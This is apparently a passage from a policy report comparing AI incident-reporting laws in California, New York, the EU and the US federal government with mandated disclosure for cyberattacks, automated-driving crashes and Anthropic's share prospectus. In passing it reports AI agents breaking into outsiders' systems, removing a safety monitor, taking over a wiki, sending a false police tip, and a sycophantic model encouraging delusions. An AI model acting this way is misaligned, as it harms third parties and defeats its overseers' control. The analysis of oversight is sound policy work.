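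California's rules almost certainly wouldn't require OpenAI to report the incident, even if GPT-4o were above the threshold. Nobody stole the model's weights, and OpenAI could withdraw it within days. The model misled users by flattering them, but it didn't deceive OpenAI to defeat monitoring. A user might have been hurt after following its advice, but only a very loose reading would count that as a "loss of control" of the model. New York's rules probably wouldn't require a report either, since they closely follow California's.

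The EU's rules for general-purpose models are the only ones in the table that might have required a report. GPT-4o probably passes the lower European computing threshold. The Act covers incidents that lead "directly or indirectly" to serious harm to a person's health, which under the code includes mental health. If OpenAI learned that a user had been hospitalised after the model encouraged a delusion, it would have to consider whether the model had contributed.

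OpenAI would first have to learn of such cases, though, and in the spring of 2025 it wasn't looking for them. If a reporting duty applies only once a company knows of harm, a company that doesn't look for harm will have little to report.

Laws built around single incidents also don't clearly cover a small rise in the rate of harm across many people. If an update raised the share of users in a mental health crisis by 0.01 percentage points, that would mean 50,000 more people in crisis among 500 million weekly users, but the company might be unable to show that the model had affected any particular one of them. The EU's high-risk rules wouldn't help either, because an ordinary chatbot isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

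### How many reports governments have received

No figures on filings appear to be public, either under SB 53 or from the EU's AI Office. California must produce a yearly summary starting in January 2027. The summaries will contain only anonymous, combined information and must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. CalMatters (2025) reported that the Legislature and the governor may see the reports themselves, but that material companies call trade secrets might be redacted.

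California's system also started slowly. Mondaq noted in early 2026 that the Office of Emergency Services hadn't yet released its official reporting system and was giving developers contact details in the meantime. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that when the law passed, none of the leading companies had reached the level of danger that would require a report.

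A low count in the first summary would therefore be hard to interpret. It could mean that models had caused few or no critical incidents, that companies had missed some, or that companies had judged some to be below the threshold. The Hugging Face incident, the agents' takeover of the German wiki and Anthropic's break-ins might all be missing from the summary.

Developers do have to send California some information about less serious problems. SB 53 requires large developers to submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Officials might learn of an incident this way if it led a developer to change its assessment. The public wouldn't, because the summaries are also exempt from records requests.

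### The American federal position

Congress has passed no law that creates a general duty to report dangerous behaviour by AI models. CNA explained in September 2026 that existing federal laws cover only certain consequences of an AI failure. For example, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident matters to investors. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, so this rule may soon apply to it. But a company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear federal duty to tell anyone if there is no data breach or effect on investors or consumers.

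In October the White House appeared to announce a much wider duty. After Anthropic reported unintended actions by its models, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the visa forms, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. According to Hoefer, the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

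A statement from a White House task force doesn't create a legal duty for private companies. Congress would have to pass a law, or an agency would have to act under its existing powers. The demand also came before there was a process for meeting it, and a court could not easily enforce "immediately" as a deadline. Companies still have practical reasons to comply, since the government buys their products and can investigate them.

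The day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies published guidance that is explicitly voluntary. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). As Hoefer describes it, the guidance defines two kinds of event:

- A *control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the policies, controls or security measures that its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.
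- A *control near miss* is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

These definitions cover far more than SB 53 does. The Hugging Face attack was plainly a control incident, and so was the removal of the safety monitor in October. The definition excludes misbehaviour directed by an outsider, for example through instructions hidden in an email, because the agencies want to separate attacks on a model from cases where a model crosses a boundary unprompted. The guidance also asks companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause and strengthen controls before resuming work. A company that followed it would produce most of what a good postmortem needs, and could report incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

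Whether an event counts as a control incident depends on the operator's own rules, so a company that gives its agents few limits will have fewer control incidents than a stricter competitor whose agents behave in the same way. For example, Anthropic hadn't forbidden the model that sent the false tip to submit forms, so it isn't clear that the model broke any rule. The sycophantic GPT-4o update falls outside the definition because no agent acted against its operator's controls.

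The voluntary guidance could still acquire legal force in California. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but it breaks California law if it fails to meet that standard. The new guidance may not qualify, because it is hard to argue that a purely voluntary channel is as strict as a 15-day deadline. But the provision lets federal agencies influence state duties without waiting for Congress.

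### Proposals to widen the duties

Most proposals would extend reporting to near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that harmed someone or could have done so, but notes that experts had not agreed on a definition as of July 2025. GovAI recommends that the states and the EU include near misses and incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. The second change would matter a great deal because most of the failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved unreleased models or tests.

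GovAI also wants the rules to specify which data developers must preserve, make it easier to tell whose agent did something, and require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. These measures would address three problems from the summer of 2026. METR's records had a ten-day gap, the German wiki's moderator couldn't identify the agents' owner, and OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation. GovAI also wants regulators to check that developers make the repairs they promise, which nobody outside OpenAI could do after the GPT-4o update.

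Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more supportive of SB 53 as it stands. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, they describe the law as a way to gather evidence before governments commit to stricter rules. Companies would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies would verify their claims. But Ziosi and colleagues accept that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. By their own reasoning, incident reporting is the weakest part of the present law, because the law can't produce much evidence about failures if almost none of them meet the reporting threshold.

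J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang raise a different objection to the New York law in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026). They argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to the danger of an agent. They would consider how independently an agent works, where it is deployed and which tools it can use. They also note that the developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, often can't see what happens to it afterwards. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that freely available models running on ordinary devices could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If only the original developer has to report incidents, there may be no one with a duty to report such an attack. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to other companies involved in deploying a model.

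In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring during training and testing for "potential serious incidents". It defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack. It would probably not cover the posts on the German wiki, which anybody could edit, or the false tip to the police, because neither compromised confidential information. It would also exclude the agent that removed OpenAI's own safety monitor. The proposal is a real but narrow improvement on SB 53, and in the quoted passage OpenAI asked only for monitoring, not for a wider duty to report.

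Newsom, who had vetoed the stricter bill two years earlier, published recommendations on 18 November 2026 that include expanded incident reporting. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations would also require independent safety testing and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. California has also recently passed laws on independent bodies that assess AI systems and on a register of AI auditors. If the legislature required outside investigations, these laws could help supply the investigators.

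In Washington, one bill would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to CNA. A Senate proposal would instead impose a duty of care, requiring developers to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm and allowing the commerce secretary to ask for the evidence. The reporting bill would give the government more information about incidents that happen, though a duty of care might prevent more of them.

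### The case against wider duties

Even before the first reports under SB 53 were due, critics argued that regulation would burden small companies. Jacobs, in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, reported that the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobbying group, feared the law would discourage startups. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz thought it could slow innovation and strengthen the largest companies. This objection is fairly weak for incident reporting, because SB 53 applies only to developers of models that take enormous computing power to train, and its reporting form takes only a few lines to fill in. Monitoring agents well enough to find the incidents is the expensive part. Matias and Zhang's proposal is more open to this criticism, since it would also affect companies that build small products on other developers' models.

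In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, warns that broad definitions of an incident would produce so many reports that officials might overlook the important ones. Vague definitions would also lead each company to report different things, which would make their reports hard to compare.

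Near-miss reports could become too numerous to manage. Anthropic found milder forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2 to 4% of the training episodes it examined. If a law treated every such episode as a near miss, a million training episodes would produce 20,000 to 40,000 reports. America's aviation reporting system handles even more, but it has specialist staff to read them. A regulator could receive far fewer reports by asking for individual reports on serious near misses and periodic totals for minor ones. Totals would also suit problems like sycophancy, which show up as a change in how often something happens.

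The Forum also worries that if a law requires a full analysis within days, companies will submit premature and unreliable explanations. Anthropic's first account of its break-ins supports this concern, since the company published it within a week and later withdrew its main conclusion. But a regulator can ask for the facts first and the cause later. The EU's code of practice, for example, requires an initial report, then updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. SB 53 doesn't require companies to report a cause at all, so it gives them no reason to guess at one.

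The Forum prefers voluntary sharing for near misses and warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says this has led to concrete safety and security improvements, but it gives no examples that an outsider could check. The events of 2026 are less encouraging, because if OpenAI shared its May findings with other members, Anthropic evidently didn't search its own test records in response.

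Security is a serious reason to limit what governments publish, and a somewhat weaker reason to limit what they receive. A report that describes how an agent escaped could help an attacker, particularly before the developer has repaired the weakness. California's legislature cited this kind of danger as its reason for exempting incident reports from public records requests. Secrecy doesn't remove the risk entirely, because an office that held details of every developer's unrepaired weaknesses would be an attractive target. An early report could state what happened and who was affected, while the developer kept the working details of the attack until it had fixed the problem.

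## How complete and credible mandated corporate disclosure is

California won't publish its first summary of AI incidents until January 2027, so nobody can yet judge the AI reporting laws by their results. But companies have for years reported cyberattacks and automated-car crashes because the law requires it. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to describe its models' failures in a document that investors can sue over.

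### What a legal duty adds

When every company must answer the same questions on a fixed form, readers can see if one skips an awkward subject. A deadline limits a company's choice of when to disclose, and a signature makes someone accountable for the contents. The chief executive and finance chief of an American listed company, for example, certify its quarterly and annual reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. Readers can compare companies that report on the same form, and penalties give them a reason to believe the reports. Most voluntary postmortems have none of these features, although OpenAI's reporting policy includes fixed headings and some deadlines.

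Three American duties show how differently the law can combine them.

| | Cyber incident report | Automated-driving crash report | Registration statement for selling shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The company judges an incident important to investors | A crash soon after the automation was in use | The company wants to sell shares to the public |
| Deadline | Four business days after that judgement | Five days if serious, otherwise monthly | Before the sale |
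| Contents | Nature, scope, timing and impact | Set fields and a narrative | Business, finances and risks |
| Who answers for it | The company | The company | The company, its directors, the officers who sign, and the banks selling the shares |
| What the public sees | Everything filed | Most fields, sometimes without the narrative | Everything in the final version |

### Cyberattacks on listed companies

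The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its rule on disclosing cyber incidents on 26 July 2023, according to Free Writings' *SIFMA and Other Industry Groups Petition SEC for Rescission of Cybersecurity Disclosure* (2025). The rule took effect that December. The four-day deadline for disclosure starts when the company judges an incident to be material (important to a reasonable investor), not when the attack happens or is discovered. The company must make that judgement "without unreasonable delay". It may leave out technical details if disclosing them would hamper its response, and the attorney general can allow a delay for reasons of national security or public safety.

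The form covers four of the seven points of a complete account: the event, its extent, its timing and its effect on the company. It doesn't cover the cause, what the company knew beforehand, or what will change.

Microsoft, one of the first companies to file, reported on 19 January 2024 that attackers backed by a foreign state had been reading some employees' email since late November, including that of senior leaders. It had detected the intrusion a week earlier and said the attack had not had a material effect on its operations. Six days after the filing, Microsoft explained in a technical post that the attackers had tried common passwords on many accounts until one worked on an old test account, which didn't require a second proof of identity. The post, which no securities rule required, gave readers more information than the filing about why the attack succeeded.

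The insurer UnitedHealth filed even faster, on 22 February 2024, after an attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare, which processes payments for American hospitals and pharmacies. The filing attributed the attack to a suspected "nation-state associated" intruder, but a criminal ransomware gang was responsible. UnitedHealth also said it hadn't determined that the attack was likely to have a material financial effect, but the attack cost it about $3 billion that year. The chief executive told Congress in May that the gang had used stolen login details on a portal that, again, lacked a second check. UnitedHealth later estimated that the attack had affected about 190 million people.

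The filing may have been honest, since the company had discovered the attack only the day before. A short deadline produces early facts and poor explanations, as Anthropic's haste did in July 2026. The important question is whether somebody later forces the company to return to the subject. The SEC requires a company to amend its filing if it lacked information about the impact when it filed, but not if it later learns the cause.

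Many of the filings have also been vague about the impact of the incidents they report. The law firm Paul Hastings examined 75 disclosures by 48 companies from roughly the rule's first year and found that fewer than 10% described a material impact. Some companies had filed out of caution, before deciding whether the incident was material. In May 2024 the SEC's staff asked companies to put such voluntary reports under a different heading, so that investors could tell them apart from mandatory ones.

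### Attacks that companies kept back

The filings can't show how many attacks companies leave out. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared how share prices moved after two kinds of attacks on listed firms: those the firms disclosed themselves, and those they withheld but outsiders later discovered. In the month when the news came out, the firms' shares fell by about 0.7% for disclosed attacks and about 3.6% for withheld ones.

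Amir and his colleagues concluded that managers disclose the milder attacks and withhold the more severe ones. This resembles the evidence on the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, under which companies mostly volunteered minor violations. Amir and his colleagues also estimated from the two price reactions that managers disclose once investors think an attack is about 40% likely. That fits the theory that a company's silence works best when outsiders suspect nothing.

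The fivefold difference probably overstates the gap in severity. Investors who discover that a company has hidden an attack may sell its shares because they no longer trust the managers. The sample also can't include attacks that no outsider discovered, which might be more or less severe.

All these attacks happened before the 2023 rule, but SEC guidance from 2011 on when to disclose cyber risks and incidents already gave the firms some legal reason to report material attacks. The study is therefore evidence of how firms complied with a general duty that had no set form or deadline. It can't be used to measure how much the 2023 rule has improved compliance.

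### Penalties for misleading accounts

On 22 October 2024 the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies over how they had described intrusions. All four were affected by the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software.

| Company | What the SEC said was misleading | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Described the risk of an attack as hypothetical, although it knew of two intrusions that had taken gigabytes of data | $4 million |
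| Avaya | Said attackers had reached a "limited number" of emails, although it knew they had also reached at least 145 files | $1 million |
| Check Point | Described intrusions only in generic terms, although it knew of one | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | Left out what kind of code the attackers had taken and how many encrypted credentials they had reached | $990,000 |

The companies neither admitted nor denied the findings. In December, the bank Flagstar agreed to pay $3.55 million over a similar complaint about a 2021 attack.

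These cases mostly concerned half-truths. Avaya may have been right that the number of emails was limited, but its statement made the intrusion seem smaller than the company knew it to be. An AI developer could make the same mistake by reporting only the least serious thing an agent did. The penalties were small and came years after the events. Two of the five commissioners dissented in October, arguing that the SEC was punishing companies for leaving out details that didn't matter to investors.

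The SEC had less success against SolarWinds itself. It sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the claims, including those about the filing in which SolarWinds first disclosed the attack. SolarWinds had written that filing within days of learning of the attack, and the judge thought it gave investors a fair picture. He let the SEC pursue its fraud claims over a "Security Statement" on the company's website that praised practices such as its password policy. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025.

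The surviving claims matter most for AI developers because SolarWinds had published the statement voluntarily, largely for customers, and the judge still allowed the SEC to argue that it had deceived investors. A listed developer's safety posts may therefore carry some of the same risk as its filings. But the SEC never had to prove its case, so the ruling shows only that such a claim can reach a trial.

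### The campaign against the cyber rule

In May 2025, SIFMA, the securities industry's association, and four banking groups asked the SEC to withdraw the incident rule. Their *Petition for Rulemaking* complains of "rapid—often premature" disclosure that gives investors little they can use. UnitedHealth's filing supports that complaint to some extent. DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025) lists other arguments from critics, including problems with insurance and liability and the risk that staff will stop writing frankly to one another about an attack.

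Criminals have also tried to exploit the rule. In November 2023, before it took effect, a ransomware gang reported one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the gang's attack.

The groups raised the issue again in April 2026, after the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, began a review of what companies must disclose. In his January announcement, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he complained that the current rules elicit a lot of immaterial information. Free Writings reports that if the SEC won't withdraw the incident rule, the groups want it to cover only incidents that cause "actual harm" and material disruption. That change would exclude near misses from the rule.

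They argue that banks already report attacks to their regulators in confidence, and that a public notice shows attackers that a company is vulnerable. According to American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*, the likely result is that regulators would still hear about a serious attack promptly but investors would not. California has chosen this arrangement for AI incidents. It may well serve the regulator, but it gives outsiders nothing to compare with the company's public account.

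The incident rule was still in force when CNA described it in September 2026. Mondaq's *SEC Rulemaking Updates*, a survey of SEC proposals through mid-2026, lists no proposal to repeal it.

### When the model is the attacker

The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers an unauthorized event "on or conducted through" a company's information systems, which could describe an AI agent breaking out of a test. The SEC has also said that an accident can count, so an incident doesn't require a human attacker. But the event must put the company's own systems or information at risk. If an agent damages someone else's systems and leaves its developer's unharmed, the developer has probably not had a cybersecurity incident under this definition.

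The new federal guidance on AI control incidents recognises this problem. Hoefer explains that in a control incident the AI system is the source, while in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or information is the target. The securities rule defines an incident only by its target.

Applied to known cases, the definition gives odd results:

- Anthropic's models broke into four outside organizations. The victims, if listed, might have had to report the intrusions, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have.
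- OpenAI's agents took over one of its internal servers and read hundreds of stored secrets. That would fit the definition, so a listed OpenAI might have had to report the damage to itself while having no clear duty under this rule to report the attack on Hugging Face.
- In an incident that Anthropic learned of in April 2026, contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models they weren't supposed to use, including Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, nobody took the models' weights or reached customers' data. This also fits the definition, although outsiders suffered far less from it than from the break-ins.

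Even an incident covered by the rules must be reported only if it is material, and the same failure becomes less material as the company grows. A lawsuit or a long pause in training could make an AI incident material enough to mention in a regular report. Investors would then read first about the cost to the company, and might learn nothing about the behaviour that caused it.

### The Standing General Order on automated driving

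Car companies have a duty much closer to the one AI developers might face, because they must report crashes involving their own products. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) created this duty in June 2021 with its Standing General Order, which covers driverless cars and cars whose driver-assistance software can steer and control speed at the same time while a human supervises. A company must report a qualifying crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA can fine a company daily for failing to report, up to a total of more than $100 million.

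A great strength of the order is that the company must report even if it doesn't accept the damaging explanation that its software was at fault. An equivalent rule for AI agents would require a report whenever an agent entered an outside system without permission, whatever the developer thought of the agent's intentions.

Companies fill in the same fields for each crash, and NHTSA publishes the results as a table, but a common form alone doesn't make the numbers comparable. In the first release, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes, or about 70%. Tesla had many cars with driver assistance on the road, and they automatically sent crash data back to the company. A manufacturer whose cars don't do this may learn of a crash only from a customer's complaint. NHTSA warned readers about this difference and about the lack of data on how far each company's cars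 had driven.

Public crash reports often lack the most useful field, the written narrative. A company may ask NHTSA to withhold it as confidential business information, along with the software version and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. Tesla has routinely withheld its narratives, whereas Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has generally let NHTSA publish them. A reader can therefore learn that a Tesla hit something, and the weather and speed at the time, but not how the crash unfolded. NHTSA sees the full text, so the redaction mainly limits what the public can check.

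A revision that took effect in June 2025 loosened the crash-reporting requirements. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, instead of one day for a first report and ten for an update. They no longer have to report a crash involving driver assistance just because a vehicle needs towing, and they have to report minor crashes of driverless cars only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. The longer deadline may produce better first reports, but the towing change makes it hard to compare the number of driver-assistance crashes before and after June 2025.

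The deadline also works only if the company meets it. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes, a delay that came to light only when the regulator compared dates. Tesla blamed the delay, perhaps correctly, on a fault in its data collection that it said it had fixed.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

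Cruise's staff reviewed the taxi's video overnight, and by the next morning many of them knew that the taxi had dragged the woman. That day the company spoke to reporters and met city, state and federal officials, emphasising the human driver's role and the taxi's braking. Reporters saw a clip that ended before the taxi moved again. Cruise also sent NHTSA the first report required by the Standing General Order, and then the ten-day update. It did not mention the dragging in either.

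California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, said Cruise had shown it a video that ended with the taxi's first stop and that Cruise hadn't disclosed any further movement. The department learned of that movement from another government agency, then asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits and published its reasons, which is how most people learned of the dragging.

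Cruise said it had shown the department the complete video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, published a partial explanation in January 2024. Cruise had tried to play the whole video at its meetings, but a poor internet connection interfered, at least at the meeting with the department. Its employees had decided to let the video "speak for itself" and never mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees knew about it before those meetings. The investigators blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and they didn't find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive anyone.

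Cruise paid for this investigation, so it deserves some caution, although its findings made the company look very bad. It also came closest to Allspaw's second story, because it explained how so many people could know an essential fact without any of them telling a regulator. An engineering firm working with the lawyers examined the taxi and found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and therefore chose to pull over. The mandated reports contained neither explanation.

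The penalties came slowly and from several directions:

| Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended the driverless permits, October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500, June 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, September 2024 |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 after Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, November 2024 |

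The three fines add up to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that had cost GM more than $10 billion. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. It took its driverless cars off the road nationwide and recalled 950 of them to fix their software. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company dismissed nine other executives and about a quarter of its staff in December. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, though it also cited the cost and growing competition.

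Cruise left information out of its report to NHTSA even though the Standing General Order set a form, a deadline and penalties. The omission was exposed because a second agency had different information and Cruise couldn't plausibly refuse to hand over a video. But the order did make the omission punishable, because it required a written report that prosecutors could later compare with what Cruise's employees knew. They would have had a much harder case if Cruise had only posted a misleading account on its website.

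California's Department of Motor Vehicles could demand Cruise's video and suspend the permit its cars needed to operate if it objected to what the video showed. For an AI incident, the nearest equivalent to that video is the agents' transcripts, which METR examined only because OpenAI invited it to. The state office that receives AI incident reports under SB 53 has no comparable permit to suspend.

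### Anthropic as a company selling shares

Before selling shares to the American public, a company files a registration statement, called an S-1. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft. More than seven weeks later, it began searching its test records for break-ins. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October.

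The S-1 is more credible than a blog post because investors can sue over it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can recover losses if the document contained an important false statement or left out an important fact that the law required. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors, signing officers and the banks selling the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. The S-1's credibility does not come from an SEC check, since its cover states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

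Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That sum is roughly the upper limit on damages, because buyers can't recover more than the offering price. Any realistic claim would be far smaller, because buyers lose money only if the shares fall, and Anthropic can reduce the damages by showing that something else caused the fall. But even a small fraction of that sum would far exceed the $1 million per violation that California can impose under SB 53.

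#### What the S-1 adds to the earlier posts

The filing reports that four models gained access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic had already disclosed three of these failures in July and the fourth in September, but NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* called them "previously undisclosed". The mistake suggests that a filing reaches people who haven't read the company's technical posts.

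The S-1 describes only one incident in some detail, and it appears to be the fourth. An early version of a model was given an impossible task, so it used a stored password to become administrator of an outside system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and read somebody's personal data. Anthropic's September account had also explained why the model couldn't give up.

The filing points to a configuration error in tests designed by an outside partner as the cause, according to *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular. That was Anthropic's main explanation in July. By September it had added "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" in the models, but neither term appears in press accounts of the S-1. Still, the filing doesn't present the models as blameless, since it concedes elsewhere that models have evaded network restrictions and given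 themselves permissions.

Another incident makes the configuration error seem a weaker general explanation. In August, Anthropic had discussed a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, so its access did not result from a misconfiguration.

| | Anthropic's posts, July to September 2026 | S-1, October 2026 |
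|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three, later four | Four |
| Why the models could do it | A test environment left online | The same |
| Why the models did it | Hundreds of reruns, tests of what the models believed, and a published transcript | An impossible task, in the case it describes |
| Effect on development | Suspended some outside tests and paused riskier training | The same, and a delay of more than a month to a new base model for a separate security reason |
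| Effect on the business | Hardly discussed | Possible lawsuits, lost revenue, regulation and damage to its reputation |

The posts explain causes far better than the S-1, which is better on liability and cost. In the S-1, Anthropic warns that actions like the break-ins could "adversely affect our reputation and brand, business, financial condition, and results of operations", as quoted in NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. It also tells investors that people harmed by its models might sue and that its insurance might not be enough, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

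The delay to the base model seems to have become widely known only through the filing. Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training to improve its defences against theft of the model. It warned that further pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. This is relevant to how much caution costs a developer, though Anthropic gave no figure.

The filing also didn't give the cost of Anthropic's safety research, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), which was based on an earlier version. That month, Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. So even on cost, the mandated document wasn't always more informative than voluntary disclosure.

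#### Why the S-1 mentions the incidents at all

The Unisys case suggests one reason. The SEC penalised Unisys for describing a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened. Anthropic's filing would have repeated that mistake if it had warned only that agents could break into other people's systems, when four models had already done so. A duty to list risks therefore indirectly leads companies to disclose past failures, even though the form has no heading for them.

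But the same duty encourages companies to list every possible risk. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in a 335-page document, compared with 38 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. The risk section begins on page 26, and the break-ins appear on page 48, among warnings about chip supplies, data centres and staff morale. A long list protects the company, since investors can hardly complain later about a risk the prospectus named, but it doesn't help readers work out which risks have already occurred.

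In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company had played down the danger "quite a lot". In his view, it treated problems with its models' behaviour mostly as ordinary business matters because it wanted to sound like a normal company. The filing does mention "existential risks to humanity", but a company can name the worst possible outcome in a prospectus and still say little about why a particular model ignored evidence that it was attacking a real company.

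The form also doesn't require the information readers would need to test the company's account. In September, Congressman Greg Casar complained that Anthropic hadn't told him how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized container, or whether the company had reported those events to anyone. That count would let readers compare developers, as NHTSA's table lets them compare car companies. Securities law requires a company to disclose it only if it would matter to investors.

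### Developers inside larger listed companies

Anthropic must now update its risk factors in regular reports. If a future failure isn't covered by the four-day rule, it may not appear in a filing until the next of these reports. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every three, so the wait could double.

In 2026, Google and Meta each confirmed test incidents that had happened months earlier. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, appears to have described those incidents in a securities filing, though both companies were publicly listed throughout. They may have had no duty to do so. If their models affected only outsiders, the incidents probably fell outside the SEC's definition, and Alphabet is so large that few failures of this kind could be material. An incident costing $100 million would have equaled less than 0.03% of its 2024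 revenue of $350 billion.

Anthropic, which had only one business to describe and was raising money from the public for the first time, included the same sort of event in its prospectus. Securities law can therefore require more disclosure about an incident from a company that makes only AI models than from a conglomerate whose model did the same thing, even though the incident would be no different for the owner of the system the model broke into.
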